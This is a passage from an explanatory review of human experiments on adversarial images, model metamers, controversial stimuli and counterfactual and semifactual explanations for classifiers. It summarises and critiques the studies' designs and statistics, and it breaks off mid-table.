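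Elimination does not fully explain the agreement, since 28.5% is still significantly above chance. When Zhou and Firestone offered the network's second choice as the alternative, such as "pretzel" for a pattern labelled "bagel", people still preferred its first choice 62% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the second choice of such a confident network need not be the hardest alternative for a person. They used their own judgement to pick alternatives that would be hard, so their 28.5% shows how far agreement can fall and should not be taken as the general rate.

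Agreement also varied greatly between images. A pattern labelled "chain-link fence" looks like a chain-link fence, and many people chose that label, but agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 patterns. In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues replaced patterns with others that the same algorithm had made for the same labels. The network was equally confident about the patterns that a separate group had picked as most like their class and those picked as least like it, but agreement was well above chance for the first set and below chance for the second.

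Patterns that fool many networks do not necessarily contain something people can see too. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 patterns that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. When the alternative labels suited the visible features, people chose the networks' label less often than chance. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

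A person who receives an explanation usually already knows the network's label, which makes it easy to find a resemblance. Someone who reads "volcano" beside the orange curve may well conclude that the curve caused the label. These experiments cannot show whether it did, because they compare only labels, and a person and a network can reach the same label using different features.

### Faint changes seen briefly

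Zhou and Firestone did not test images like the ostrich photographs, in which tiny changes cover the whole picture. They doubted that people could guess the label of such an image even with only two options. They added that this failure might reflect the limits of human eyesight more than the way people recognise objects. Some of these changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make changes to images that would affect people. They attacked ten networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave the networks a layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the human eye does. Colour values could change by up to 32 levels out of 255. A change of that size is noticeable on a screen, but people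 with unlimited time generally still give the picture its original label.

The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. Some pictures had the adversarial change added upside down, so that it was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture. On two networks that had not been used to make the changes, the upright version succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the upside-down version altered fewer than 1.5% of the labels.

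People also made more mistakes with the proper version. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in what appear to be the same data. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 were less accurate with the proper version than with the upside-down one.

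People may have made these errors because the change hid part of the cat, such as the edge of an ear, that the same change turned upside down left clear, and not because the cat looked like a dog. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task without a time limit, people still made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures, compared with 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that hidden detail may have caused some of the original effect.

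Elsayed and colleagues ran a second test that avoids most of this problem. They asked people to choose between two wrong answers, for example whether a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog" showed a cat or a dog. With changes of up to 40 levels, people chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. Hiding part of an aeroplane would not obviously make people prefer "dog" to "cat", so the change itself probably resembled a dog in some way. The bias was significant only for quicker answers and disappeared in the slowest third.

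### Faint changes with time to look

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the changes to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. In each of three experiments, nearly 400 people compared two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for how far their choices exceeded 50%, averaged over the four sizes of change.

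| Original photograph | The two versions | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| a cat | altered towards "cat", and away from it | 3 to 5 points |
| not a cat | altered towards "cat", and with the same change mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| neither a cat nor a truck | altered towards "cat", and towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

The last comparison is the most convincing because the same two pictures, of an omelette for example, can be used to ask both "which is more like a cat?" and "which is more like a truck?". People's answers depended on the question, so they were not simply choosing the sharper or more distorted picture.

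In this last experiment, people picked the targeted version 52% of the time when the changes were 2 levels. A network not used to make the changes picked it 85.3% of the time. The human effect is statistically reliable but small, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.18 (the average excess over chance divided by the spread between participants). People would score 52% if they noticed a hint of the right class in one pair out of 25 and guessed on the rest.

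People can also favor the other class in their choices without seeing it in the picture. When they had to classify single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and that people have separate concepts for looking like something and appearing to be it. A standard classifier cannot make that distinction because it has to return one of its labels. In the side-by-side comparison, people judge only resemblance, so they can find that an omelette looks slightly more like a cat even though it is still obviously an omelette.

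This bias is far too weak for an invisible change to be a useful explanation to one person looking at one pair. It does support Ilyas and colleagues' claim that some adversarial changes contain real information about the class. If the changes were only quirks of the networks, they should not push people's choices in the same direction. But the three experiments used changes that fooled several networks together, which favours patterns that networks share. A contrast case usually comes from a search on a single network, and Crawford and colleagues found that the smallest changes that work there are often quirks of that network.

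Veerabadran and colleagues also compared two kinds of network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a picture. A self-attention network, the design behind vision transformers, divides the picture into patches and can relate any patch to any other from the start. Both were about 86% accurate on ImageNet. When the researchers repeated the last of the three experiments with changes from each network separately, people chose the targeted version 51.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 52.5% for the self-attention one. The difference was not significant.

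People compared one version of a photograph from each network, both altered by up to 16 levels towards the same class. They chose the self-attention network's version as more like that class about 60% to 63% of the time. Its changes followed the photograph's edges more closely, and people's choices correlated weakly with how much edge structure the changes contained. This suggests that the choice of network affects how visible a contrast case is, but with only two networks, the cause could be something other than self-attention. Both networks date from 2023 or earlier, so current vision models may give different results.

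### Images with the same internal activity

Counterparts to these experiments, in which the network's label stays the same, use model metamers, images that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a natural image does. In research on perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested whether people can recognise model metamers.

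They started with a photograph and recorded the network's activity *A* at one stage, meaning the numbers that one of its layers produces. They then gave the network an image of random noise, recorded its activity *A*′ at the same stage, and used the gradient to adjust the pixels so as to reduce

‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖.

The network's weights stayed fixed during the 24,000 steps. Feather and colleagues kept the result only if the two images' activity matched better than that of randomly paired training images and the network gave both images the same label. If the activity matches at one stage, it matches at every later stage, because each stage receives input only from the previous one. Earlier stages may still respond differently to the two images.

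In the toy classifier, every input that scores 12 is a metamer of (3, 2, 2) at the output. An alterfactual search would look for the most distant of these inputs, but the metamer search starts with noise and stops when the activity matches, so it does not deliberately make the result look different from the photograph.

People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "oven", so guesses would be right about 6% of the time. Metamers from the early stages closely resembled the photographs, and people could recognise them. Recognition fell for metamers from later stages and was close to chance for those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks still labelled these images correctly. The result held for all ten standard image networks. People's recognition of spoken words declined in the same way with metamers from two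 speech-recognition networks.

A picture can therefore match a photograph in nearly everything that determines a network's label and still be unrecognisable to people. Most other networks also failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinary network. The metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones people recognised too. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Anyone who generates a same-label case could easily test it on several other networks before showing it to people.

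Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in all five image networks where Feather and colleagues first tested it. Training on random changes of the same size did not have this effect. People still recognised metamers from the networks' late stages less well than natural photographs. Robustness to attacks also predicted recognisability poorly. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

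These results are compatible with the earlier finding that adversarially trained networks are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples, because the two tests use different images. An invariance-based example contains a small change that matters to people, and adversarial training can teach a network to ignore such changes. The metamer search starts from noise, far from any photograph, and tests what else the network accepts.

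Feather and colleagues also tried adding a term that favours smooth images. This made metamers from an ordinary AlexNet easier to recognise, but adversarial training helped more. They left the term out of their main tests because it would hide part of what the network ignores.

Nobody can yet measure activity in the human visual system precisely enough to generate human metamers in the same way. *MAME* instead describes an approach that uses people's perceptual feedback to explore metamers.

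### Letting people decide between two networks

Many of these experiments make people choose one of the labels on offer, so people cannot answer that they see none of them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, let people rate every class separately, so someone who saw no digit in an image could give all ten digits a probability of zero. They also looked for images on which two networks disagree, instead of attacking one network and assuming that people would keep the original label.

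To find an image that network A labels "7" and network B labels "3", the search starts with noise and follows the gradient to increase

min{*p*A(7), 1 − *p*A(3), *p*B(3), 1 − *p*B(7)},

where *p*A(7) is the probability of a 7 according to network A, and likewise for the others. Suppose A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, while B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.2 for a 7. The four numbers are then 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, so the image scores 0.8. If both networks were confident of a 7, *p*B(3) would be close to zero, and so would the score. Golan and colleagues treated an image as sufficiently controversial if it scored at least 0.75.

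When two networks label an image differently, they cannot both be right, so people's answers will contradict at least one of them. The search for such images needs no limit on the size of the change to an image and no assumption about how people will label the result.

The researchers compared nine models on handwritten digits, using 30 people's ratings of 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. They also compared seven models on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, using ratings from 60 people. They scored each model by how closely its probabilities correlated with each person's ratings.

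When both networks in a pair had ordinary training, the images usually looked meaningless to people, which counts against both networks. Adding images without digits to the training set did not solve the problem. Images made with some adversarially trained digit networks contained traces of real digits, and people tended to agree with those networks about which digit an image showed. The best results came from models that learn what images of each class look like as well as how to tell the classes apart. For digits, the best model had a separate generative network for each class and chose the class whose network best accounted for the image.

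The other participants' average ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. The model that predicted people's ratings best overall did worse than standard classifiers on ordinary handwritten digits. An auditor who used only controversial images to choose a digit classifier could therefore pick one that agrees less with people on the ordinary digits it will be used to read.

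## The contrast cases people make and prefer

Golan and colleagues had people rate pictures that a search had produced. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, had people make the contrast cases themselves. They gave participants pictures that a network had misclassified and asked them to edit each one so that the network would classify it correctly. They compared these edits with the output of four algorithms given the same pictures.

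### Correcting a network's mistakes by hand

The network labelled 98.93% of MNIST test digits correctly, and the researchers picked 50 at random from the 107 it got wrong. Each of 42 participants edited all 50. Participants saw the correct label and the program's label, for example a 5 labelled "3", and were asked to change the image "to help the program correctly label the image as a 5". They could draw or erase on an enlarged copy, which the tool then shrank back to 28 by 28 pixels. The researchers asked half of the participants to make the smallest changes possible.

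Five other people edited 30 pictures from QuickDraw, a collection of doodles drawn in 20 seconds each. A second network of the same design had learned to sort these doodles into bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas.

The four algorithms were Min-Edit (Wachter and colleagues' search, here with Manhattan distance), CEM-PN (the search for pertinent negatives), VLK (the prototype method) and Revise (a search through an autoencoder's codes). Each algorithm returns one picture per mistake, so the researchers averaged the human edits of each image, pixel by pixel, and compared the average with the algorithms' pictures.

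On the digits, people's edits were significantly further from the originals than those of Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK, by both Manhattan and Euclidean distance. People asked to make the smallest possible changes altered the digits less than other participants did, but still more than these three algorithms. The drawings showed much the same pattern. Revise's digits, however, were further from the originals than people's by Manhattan distance, and not reliably different by Euclidean distance.

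Averaging may explain part of this exception. Suppose two people each add one white pixel to a black background, in different places. Each edit is a distance of 1 from the original by either measure. Their average has two grey pixels at half brightness, so its Manhattan distance is still 1 but its Euclidean distance is only 0.71. Individual edits may therefore typically have been further from the original than Revise's picture, even though the averaged edit was not. Averaging can only shrink the human distances, so it strengthens the result for the other three algorithms.

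The network had labelled one doodle of a helicopter "mushroom", and people added rotor blades to it, while three of the algorithms changed a few pixels imperceptibly and Revise found no solution. The network also labelled an unfinished doodle of a pizza "mushroom", and people drew the missing parts. In both experiments, people added pixels more often than they erased them. This fits the psychologist Ruth Byrne's observation that people imagining an alternative tend to add something to the situation rather than remove something.

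### Closer to a typical member of the class

Delaney and colleagues also measured how well each edited picture fitted its new class. They estimated the network's confidence by running it repeatedly with different units switched off at random and averaging the results. Another measure compared how crowded the data were around the edited picture with how crowded they were around its neighbours, and higher values meant a better fit.

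| Who or what made the edit | Confidence, digits | Confidence, drawings | Fit with nearby data, digits | Fit with nearby data, drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.12 |

People's edits had by far the highest confidence, but Revise and VLK fitted the nearby data better. Revise also did better than people on two other measures for the drawings, but its scores exclude the many drawings for which it found no solution.

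The gap in confidence arises partly because a search for the smallest change stops soon after the label switches, when the network's confidence in the new label is still low. High confidence doesn't make a picture a good example of its class, since networks can also assign high confidence to fooling images, which people can't recognise.

A comparison with typical members of the target class is more informative. The researchers treated two images as similar if training on either one would adjust the network's weights in the same direction. By this measure, people's edits were closer to typical examples than any algorithm's, for both digits and drawings. Averaging helps people's results here because individual quirks partly cancel out, and the average of 42 people's 5s may look more typical than any one of them. In another test, a simple classifier learned only from the 50 edited digits. With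 people's edits, it reached 50.05% of the accuracy that 50 well-chosen typical digits allow. With VLK's edits, it reached 49.25%, so the human advantage on that test was tiny.

### Why people may have changed so much

Nobody in the experiment chose between explanations, although Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations close to typical examples of the other class. Participants were asked to help a program, and in the procedure the researchers describe, they did not see how the network labelled their edits. They couldn't know how small a change would be enough, even when the instructions asked for the smallest one, so the safest way to help was to make the 5 unmistakable.

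Researchers could test this with a tool that shows the network's label after every stroke. If people kept drawing after the label changed, they would be aiming for something other than a correct label.

The sample also limits the conclusion. All the participants were computer-science students at one university, and only five edited the drawings, including the rotor-blade example. The network had misclassified every picture, so participants always edited towards the class they already saw. They might make different kinds of edits if asked to turn a clear 9 into a 4.

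Even with a larger sample and a better tool, the experiment could not have shown which features the network used. The participants knew only the picture, its true label and the wrong label. Suppose one network calls the helicopter a mushroom because of its outline, and another because of a stray mark in a corner. The participants would add rotor blades in both cases, which might correct both networks. The edits reflect what people think a helicopter looks like. Like the prototype search that doubled *b* in the toy input, they can change features that the network doesn't use.

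Human edits are better for judging whether a contrast case is readable. They show what people change to make a picture belong to a class, and many of these changes, like the rotor blades, have names. This is close to what Browne and Swift ask of an explanation. An algorithm whose changes look like these will probably be easier to follow, whether or not it is faithful to the network.

### Rating cases from competing algorithms

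Most researchers who involve people show them finished contrast cases. In *Capturing Users' Reality* (2021), Förster, Hühn and colleagues tested a method that penalises rare combinations of features in tabular data. They applied it to a neural network that sorts German houses into eight price ranges. For comparison, they adapted Wachter and colleagues' method to handle categorical features such as heating type.

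The researchers asked 46 students to rate houses near their place of study for how real and how typical they seemed, on a scale from 0 to 3. Some houses were real listings, and others were fakes made by drawing each feature separately at random.

| Houses | Realism | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| new method | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| adapted older method | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| real listings | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| random fakes | 1.06 | 0.82 |

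The new method scored significantly higher than the older one on both. The students rated its houses as slightly more realistic than real ones, but the difference was not significant. Real listings got only 1.70 out of 3, which suggests the students were not very good at recognising a real house from a list of features.

The students then compared pairs of houses that the network had put in different price ranges. They rated how much they agreed that "the houses differ exactly in the variables that explain the difference in price". The new method got the higher rating in 63% of the comparisons, although students also tended to say that its houses differed in too many variables. Neither result was statistically significant at the usual threshold. The new method changed a median of six features per house, compared with three for the older method.

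In one of its pairs, the price range rises from €200,000–350,000 to €600,000–800,000. The second house is 7 square metres larger and in better condition, with floor heating and two more parking spaces. A student can reasonably agree that renovation raises the price of a house without knowing whether the network raised its estimate for that reason. Four features changed together, and the students could not find out which of them affected the estimate. Their ratings measure how well the pair matches their own beliefs about house prices.

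If the usual computed measures predicted such ratings, they could easily replace them. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested this with 85 cases that the prototype method had generated from data about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. The classifiers were sets of decision trees. The researchers asked 167 people, about 24 per case, to judge whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the prediction was accurate. They then combined the answers into one rating.

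The researchers computed seven measures for the same cases, including the number of changed features and the distance from the original. Only one correlated significantly with the combined rating across all the cases. It compares how close a case is to known examples of its new class with how close it is to examples of other classes. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. None of the other correlations reached 0.1.

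Some correlations were stronger within single datasets, but their direction sometimes differed between datasets. For example, the variety of the changed features correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Liedeker and colleagues also trained several kinds of model to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the measures, and on average the predictions were worse than guessing the mean rating.

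The study had at most 30 cases per dataset, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships, and all the cases came from one algorithm. Its results are still a good reason not to treat a short distance or few changes as evidence that people will like an explanation.

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) instead starts from the opinions of 206 people, who rated 30 table-based cases for satisfaction and seven other qualities, such as feasibility, trust and completeness. These ratings can show which opinions are correlated, but a researcher who wanted to predict satisfaction with a new case from the other qualities would still need people to rate it.

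### Adding a reason to "even if"

Fewer studies have examined which same-label cases people prefer. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, argue that an ordinary semifactual leaves out why the label stayed the same. In their example, a bank approves Mark's application for a $20,000 loan. From an ordinary semifactual, he learns that the bank would have approved even $65,000. Their version adds that this is because he has a fair credit score.

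Their method first looks for an input that differs from the original as much as possible in one feature and as little as possible in the others. This input must keep the same label and be reasonably likely given the data. The method then moves from the original to this input in small steps and estimates at each step how much every feature contributes to the label. They argue that in a good semifactual, the changed feature's contribution falls while another feature's contribution rises. The explanation names the feature whose contribution rises most.

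But a feature can keep the label from changing without contributing more to the score. In the toy classifier, when *a* falls from 3 to 0, the label stays positive only because *c* is 2, yet *c* adds 8 points both before and after the change. The method would need to use a criterion other than a rise in contribution to identify *c* as the reason.

Aryal and Keane tested the explanations on two groups of 15 people recruited online. Each person saw 32 loan applications and chose which of two explanations would be more useful to the customer. The first group chose between semifactuals with and without the added reason. The second chose between plain semifactuals that the method rated good and ones it rated bad.

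| Preferred explanation | Loan accepted | Loan refused |
|---|---|---|
| with the added reason, over plain | 69% | 80% |
| "good" semifactual, over "bad" | 69% | 81% |

The researchers report a highly significant preference for the added reason. The study had only 15 people, so their test must have treated each choice as independent. This overstates the certainty, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

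The first comparison also does not show what people liked about the longer version. It gave them a reason, but they could not check whether the reason was correct. A third version that gave an irrelevant feature as the reason would show whether they preferred a correct reason or just any reason. In the second comparison, the good semifactuals changed the loan or another feature by more than the bad ones did. An applicant might well find hearing about a much larger loan more useful than hearing about a slightly larger one, without learning anything more about the classifier.

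Both groups judged loan applications. Aryal and Keane leave images to future work. It isn't obvious how to add such a reason to a picture, because the changed feature and the feature that keeps the label the same may both lack names.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

People can find an explanation useful without learning much from it. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, measured both how useful people found explanations and how much they learned from them in an online game. Players chose how many leaves from each of five plants to feed a group of aliens, and a decision tree determined how the group grew or shrank. After every two rounds, players saw what they had chosen and what would have worked better.

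For one group of players, the better choice was the closest one the program could compute, while for the other it had to come from the tree's training data, which is one way to make a case plausible. The researchers expected the plausible cases to help more. Of the 100 people they recruited, 74 passed the checks for attention and effort.

The result was the opposite. Players who saw the closest cases had significantly larger groups of aliens in the last two of the 12 rounds. The players' opinions did not reflect this difference. The two sets of players rated their feedback almost equally helpful, at 3.70 and 3.64, and did not differ significantly on whether they could use it or thought it would help others.

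The players who had seen the closest cases fed the aliens best, but they were, if anything, slightly worse at saying afterwards which plants had mattered. They got 2.9 of the five plants right on average, compared with 3.2 for the other players, when guessing would give 2.5. Only the higher score was significantly better than guessing, though the two scores did not differ significantly.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that the closest cases helped because they differed less from what the player had just done. The setting may also have removed the usual advantage of a plausible case, since players didn't know what aliens normally eat. Every change in the game was a change in the number of leaves, which anyone could read. With a photograph, the closest case may look identical to the original, and a player would then learn nothing from it.

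## Whether contrast cases help people predict the network

Players in the alien game learned to get good results without learning which plants had mattered. If an explanation teaches someone how a classifier works, that person should be able to predict the label it gives a new input. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) calls this task forward simulation. In counterfactual simulation, the person instead changes an input to get a different label. Delaney and colleagues report that Lucic and colleagues found people were less accurate at making such a change than at predicting an outcome.

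Researchers rarely test either skill. Delaney and colleagues cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations included any user test, and about 7% compared competing algorithms.

### Predicting labels for shoes

Mertes and colleagues compared same-label and different-label cases directly in 2024, using their generator for pictures of ankle boots and sneakers. They recruited 131 people aged 18 to 29 at a university and randomly divided them into four groups. One group saw only the original pictures. Of the other three, one also saw different-label cases, one also saw same-label cases, and one also saw both.

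Each participant predicted the network's label for eight pictures of shoes. The network had labelled two boots and two sneakers correctly, and two of each incorrectly. It makes mistakes on about 3% of ordinary test pictures, so the task mostly tested whether people could spot an unusual error. Someone who named the shoe in each picture would get four out of eight right.

The contrast cases stayed available while participants predicted, and participants could move a slider to turn the original picture into the contrast case. After each prediction, they learned the network's label and the correct one. The researchers used only pictures whose contrast cases received the intended labels.

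The table compares the groups' prediction accuracy. Cohen's *d* here is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups.

| Groups compared | Advantage of the first (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| same-label cases, no explanation | 0.79 | .002 |
| both kinds, no explanation | 0.97 | < .001 |
| same-label cases, different-label cases | 0.51 | .042 |
| both kinds, different-label cases | 0.69 | .006 |
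| different-label cases, no explanation | 0.28 | .258 |
| both kinds, same-label cases | 0.18 | .478 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.79 means the average person with same-label cases did better than about 79% of those without explanations. Different-label cases alone may have helped a little, and a study with about 33 people per group can easily miss an effect that small.

The advantage of same-label over different-label cases is less certain than it appears in the table. With six comparisons, at least one small *p*-value is more likely to occur by chance than with a single comparison. The simplest correction multiplies each *p*-value by six, which raises the one for this advantage to about .25. The other three significant results remain significant after the correction.

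After making their predictions, participants rated how relevant four features were to the network. The researchers believed that the presence of a boot shaft or a raised heel mattered, and that the shaft's width and the shoe's colour and pattern did not. The four groups did about equally well on this task (*p* = .455). The three groups that received explanations were also about equally satisfied with them, with average ratings between 3.54 and 3.65 on a five-point scale.

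Mertes and colleagues conclude that same-label cases helped people understand why the network makes a particular decision ("local" understanding), but not how it works overall ("global" understanding).

### Reading the answer off the picture

Participants may have predicted better without understanding anything new about the network. The instructions explained that the network gives a same-label case the same label as the original. Anyone who recognises the shoe in the same-label case can therefore guess the answer.

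If the network mislabels a sneaker "ankle boot", the generator will tend to turn that sneaker into something like a boot, because during training its discriminator penalised pictures that did not look typical of the network's label. A participant can then move the slider, see a boot and answer "ankle boot" without knowing which features matter.

Different-label cases also reveal the answer, but less clearly. With only two classes, a different-label case that looks like a sneaker implies that the network labelled the original "ankle boot". But if the original is a sneaker that the network mislabelled, the participant sees two very similar sneakers, and the correct answer is "ankle boot". This could explain why different-label cases helped less than same-label ones, and why participants who predicted better did not know more about the features. The feedback after each prediction would also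 have helped participants learn to infer the answer this way.

None of this proves that people read the answers off the same-label cases, since better local understanding would also raise their scores. An inexpensive check would be to ask a separate group, who know nothing about the network, which shoe each same-label case shows. If participants did better mainly on the originals whose same-label cases this group recognised as the predicted class, the participants were probably reading off the answer.

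A better experiment would have participants study some shoes with their labels and contrast cases, then predict the labels of new shoes with no contrast cases on the screen to give away the answer. In the toy classifier, for example, someone might learn that (3, 2, 2) and (3, 10, 2) are both positive and that (1, 2, 0) is negative. The test could then ask about (1, 9, 0). A person who has learned that *b* does not matter will correctly answer "negative".

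Experiments on language models use a different design. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people see an explanation of a model's answer to a question, then predict its answers to altered versions of that question. They are told to predict the model's answer regardless of which answer they believe is correct. The explanations in the human part of the study come from GPT-4, a 2023 model.

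*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a similar test in two phases. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and an altered question, then predicts the model's answer to the altered question, first without the explanation and then with it. The original answer is visible in both phases, so seeing it cannot account for an improvement between them. With shoes, the researchers could show participants a sneaker and its label, then ask how the network would label the same sneaker with a higher shaft. Participants would answer once before seeing the contrast case and once after.

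An experiment could also include deliberately poor explanations. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learn to predict an AI's labels for time series, which are measurements plotted over time. They see heat maps that overlap the decisive part of the plot by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. A similar test of contrast cases could give one group accurate cases and another group cases that change an irrelevant feature. If both groups predicted new labels equally well, participants would not be relying on the feature changes.

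### An imaginary forgery detector

The Augsburg group had tested same-label cases two years earlier, with nearly the opposite result. In *Alterfactual Explanations*, Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. The participants learned about an imaginary AI that decided whether historical documents were forged. Each document's description listed its word count, parchment colour and year of creation.

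The AI followed rules that the participants did not know. It classified a document as forged if it had at most 50 words, or if it had 51 to 150 words and light or medium parchment. It classified all other documents as authentic. The number of words always mattered, the parchment colour mattered only for documents with 51 to 150 words, and the year had no effect.

One forged document had 40 words, dark parchment and a date of 150 BC. Its different-label case had 51 words but was otherwise the same. Its same-label case also had 40 words, but the parchment was light and the date was AD 200. Participants could press a button to see such explanations while they predicted the AI's decisions on eight documents.

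Afterwards, participants rated how relevant each feature was. Those who had seen same-label cases rated relevance more accurately than those who had seen different-label cases (*d* = 0.89), both kinds (*d* = 1.24) or no explanation (*d* = 0.82). The groups' predictions did not differ significantly, with a reported *p* of .217. However, the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a *p* of about .05, so the study is weak evidence that the explanations had no effect on prediction.

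These effects are large, but they come from small groups. The researchers moved everyone who never opened an explanation into the group without explanations. The published statistics are consistent with groups of about 15 people with same-label cases, 19 with different-label cases, 11 with both and 68 with none. If the four groups were about equal at first, the researchers moved roughly 40 people.

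This undermines the random assignment. People who ignored the explanations may also have paid less attention to the task, which would make the group without explanations look worse. The comparison between same-label and different-label cases is less affected because everyone left in those groups had opened at least one explanation.

The gain in understanding came entirely from the parchment colour. The groups did not differ significantly on the year, even though the main purpose of a same-label case is to show that such a feature is irrelevant. Participants also had to rate how strongly they agreed that the colour was relevant, and it is debatable which rating is correct for a feature that matters only sometimes.

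### Why the two results differ

Knowledge of the features improved only in the document study, plausibly because participants in the 2024 study identified the relevant features very well even without explanations, so explanations could do little to improve their answers. Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already knew enough about shoes to judge which features mattered. Pictures may also be easier to understand than tables.

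It does not explain why predictions improved only in the shoe study. Mertes and colleagues point out that knowing about shoes is not enough to predict when an imperfect network will make a mistake. That explains why participants had room to improve, but not how a same-label case helped them.

Participants in the shoe study may have read the answer off the same-label case, which would explain why the two studies' results differed. Anyone can recognise a boot, but a document with 40 words, light parchment and a date of AD 200 does not look forged to someone who doesn't know the rules, so the same-label case could not reveal the answer in the document study.

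The studies also differed in feedback, classifier and participants. Participants in the shoe study saw the network's label after every prediction, while those in the document study did not. The shoe classifier was a real network, and the participants were younger and took part at a university. Comparing the studies cannot separate the effects of these differences, but an experiment that removed the contrast cases before the test could show whether participants had learned anything about the shoe classifier.

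The studies also had different results when they showed people both kinds of case. In the 2022 study, the group that saw both did poorly, and the researchers suggested that too much information had overwhelmed them. In the 2024 study, showing both improved prediction the most. The 2022 group had only about 11 people, so its poor result may have been due to chance.

### Predicting new cases without an explanation

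*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that removed the explanations before the test. Forty-five people without diabetes imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and used a program that advised them on their insulin dose. Each situation described three factors, such as planned exercise, hours of sleep or the outside temperature. The program used simple rules for six factors and ignored three others.

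Participants first worked through 18 situations with the program's advice. One group also saw two past situations similar to the current one. The program had given the same advice in one and different advice in the other. A second group saw the rule that separated the two pieces of advice, and a third received no explanation.

In the test, participants predicted the program's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that had decided it. The groups' predictions did not differ significantly (*p* = .264). People who had seen the rules were much better at naming the decisive factor, but those who had seen examples did no better than people without explanations.

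With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also did not test the kind of same-label cases that Mertes and colleagues generate, because its examples with the same advice closely resembled the current situation. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so a faulty search cannot explain the poor result for examples.

People's sense of how well they understood the program was almost completely uncorrelated with how well they could predict it (correlation −0.007). Participants who had seen rules had a stronger sense that they understood the program than participants without explanations, but their predictions were not significantly better.

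Delaney and colleagues describe a more encouraging result from Warren and colleagues, who tested a simulated app that gave advice about drinking and driving. Participants first saw the app's decisions during training, then predicted its decisions in new cases. Those who had received counterfactual explanations did better than those who had received causal explanations or none. Different-label cases can therefore help people predict new decisions, at least when the input consists of a few readable features. The two experiments used different apps and explanations, so it is hard to say why only one found a benefit.

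### Learning about birds

Some of the best-known tests with photographs don't measure whether people can predict the network. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, for example, Goyal and colleagues (2019) used a network's explanations to teach people to tell bird species apart. Their method takes a picture of each of two species and selects a small region in each. It chooses the regions so that replacing the first region's features inside the network with the second's shifts the network's classification as far as possible towards the second species. The learner then sees both regions highlighted.

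The researchers tested 26 graduate students in machine learning. In each short session, a student practised on nine pictures of two species and then classified five more from memory. When students made a mistake during practice, they learned that they were wrong. Some also saw the two highlighted regions, and others saw a heat map of the region that mattered most for the predicted species.

Students who saw the two regions classified 78.77% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 74.29% for those who saw heat maps and 71.09% for those who saw neither. The two-region group's advantage was significant only at a confidence level of 87% over the group that saw neither, and only at 51% over the heat-map group, while researchers usually require 95%. In a separate test, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4% with the two regions and 61.7% without them, but that is too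 few people to support a firm conclusion.

*Making Heads or Tails* (2022) reports a larger test in which 25 online workers learned to distinguish 155 pairs of bird classes. Its method favours regions that show the same body part, so a wing is compared with a wing instead of a leg. During training, the researchers blurred everything outside the highlighted regions. They also replaced the birds' names with "class A" and "class B", because a name such as "red-headed woodpecker" reveals what to look for.

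| Method | Random pairs of pictures | Pairs chosen to favour matching body parts |
|---|---|---|
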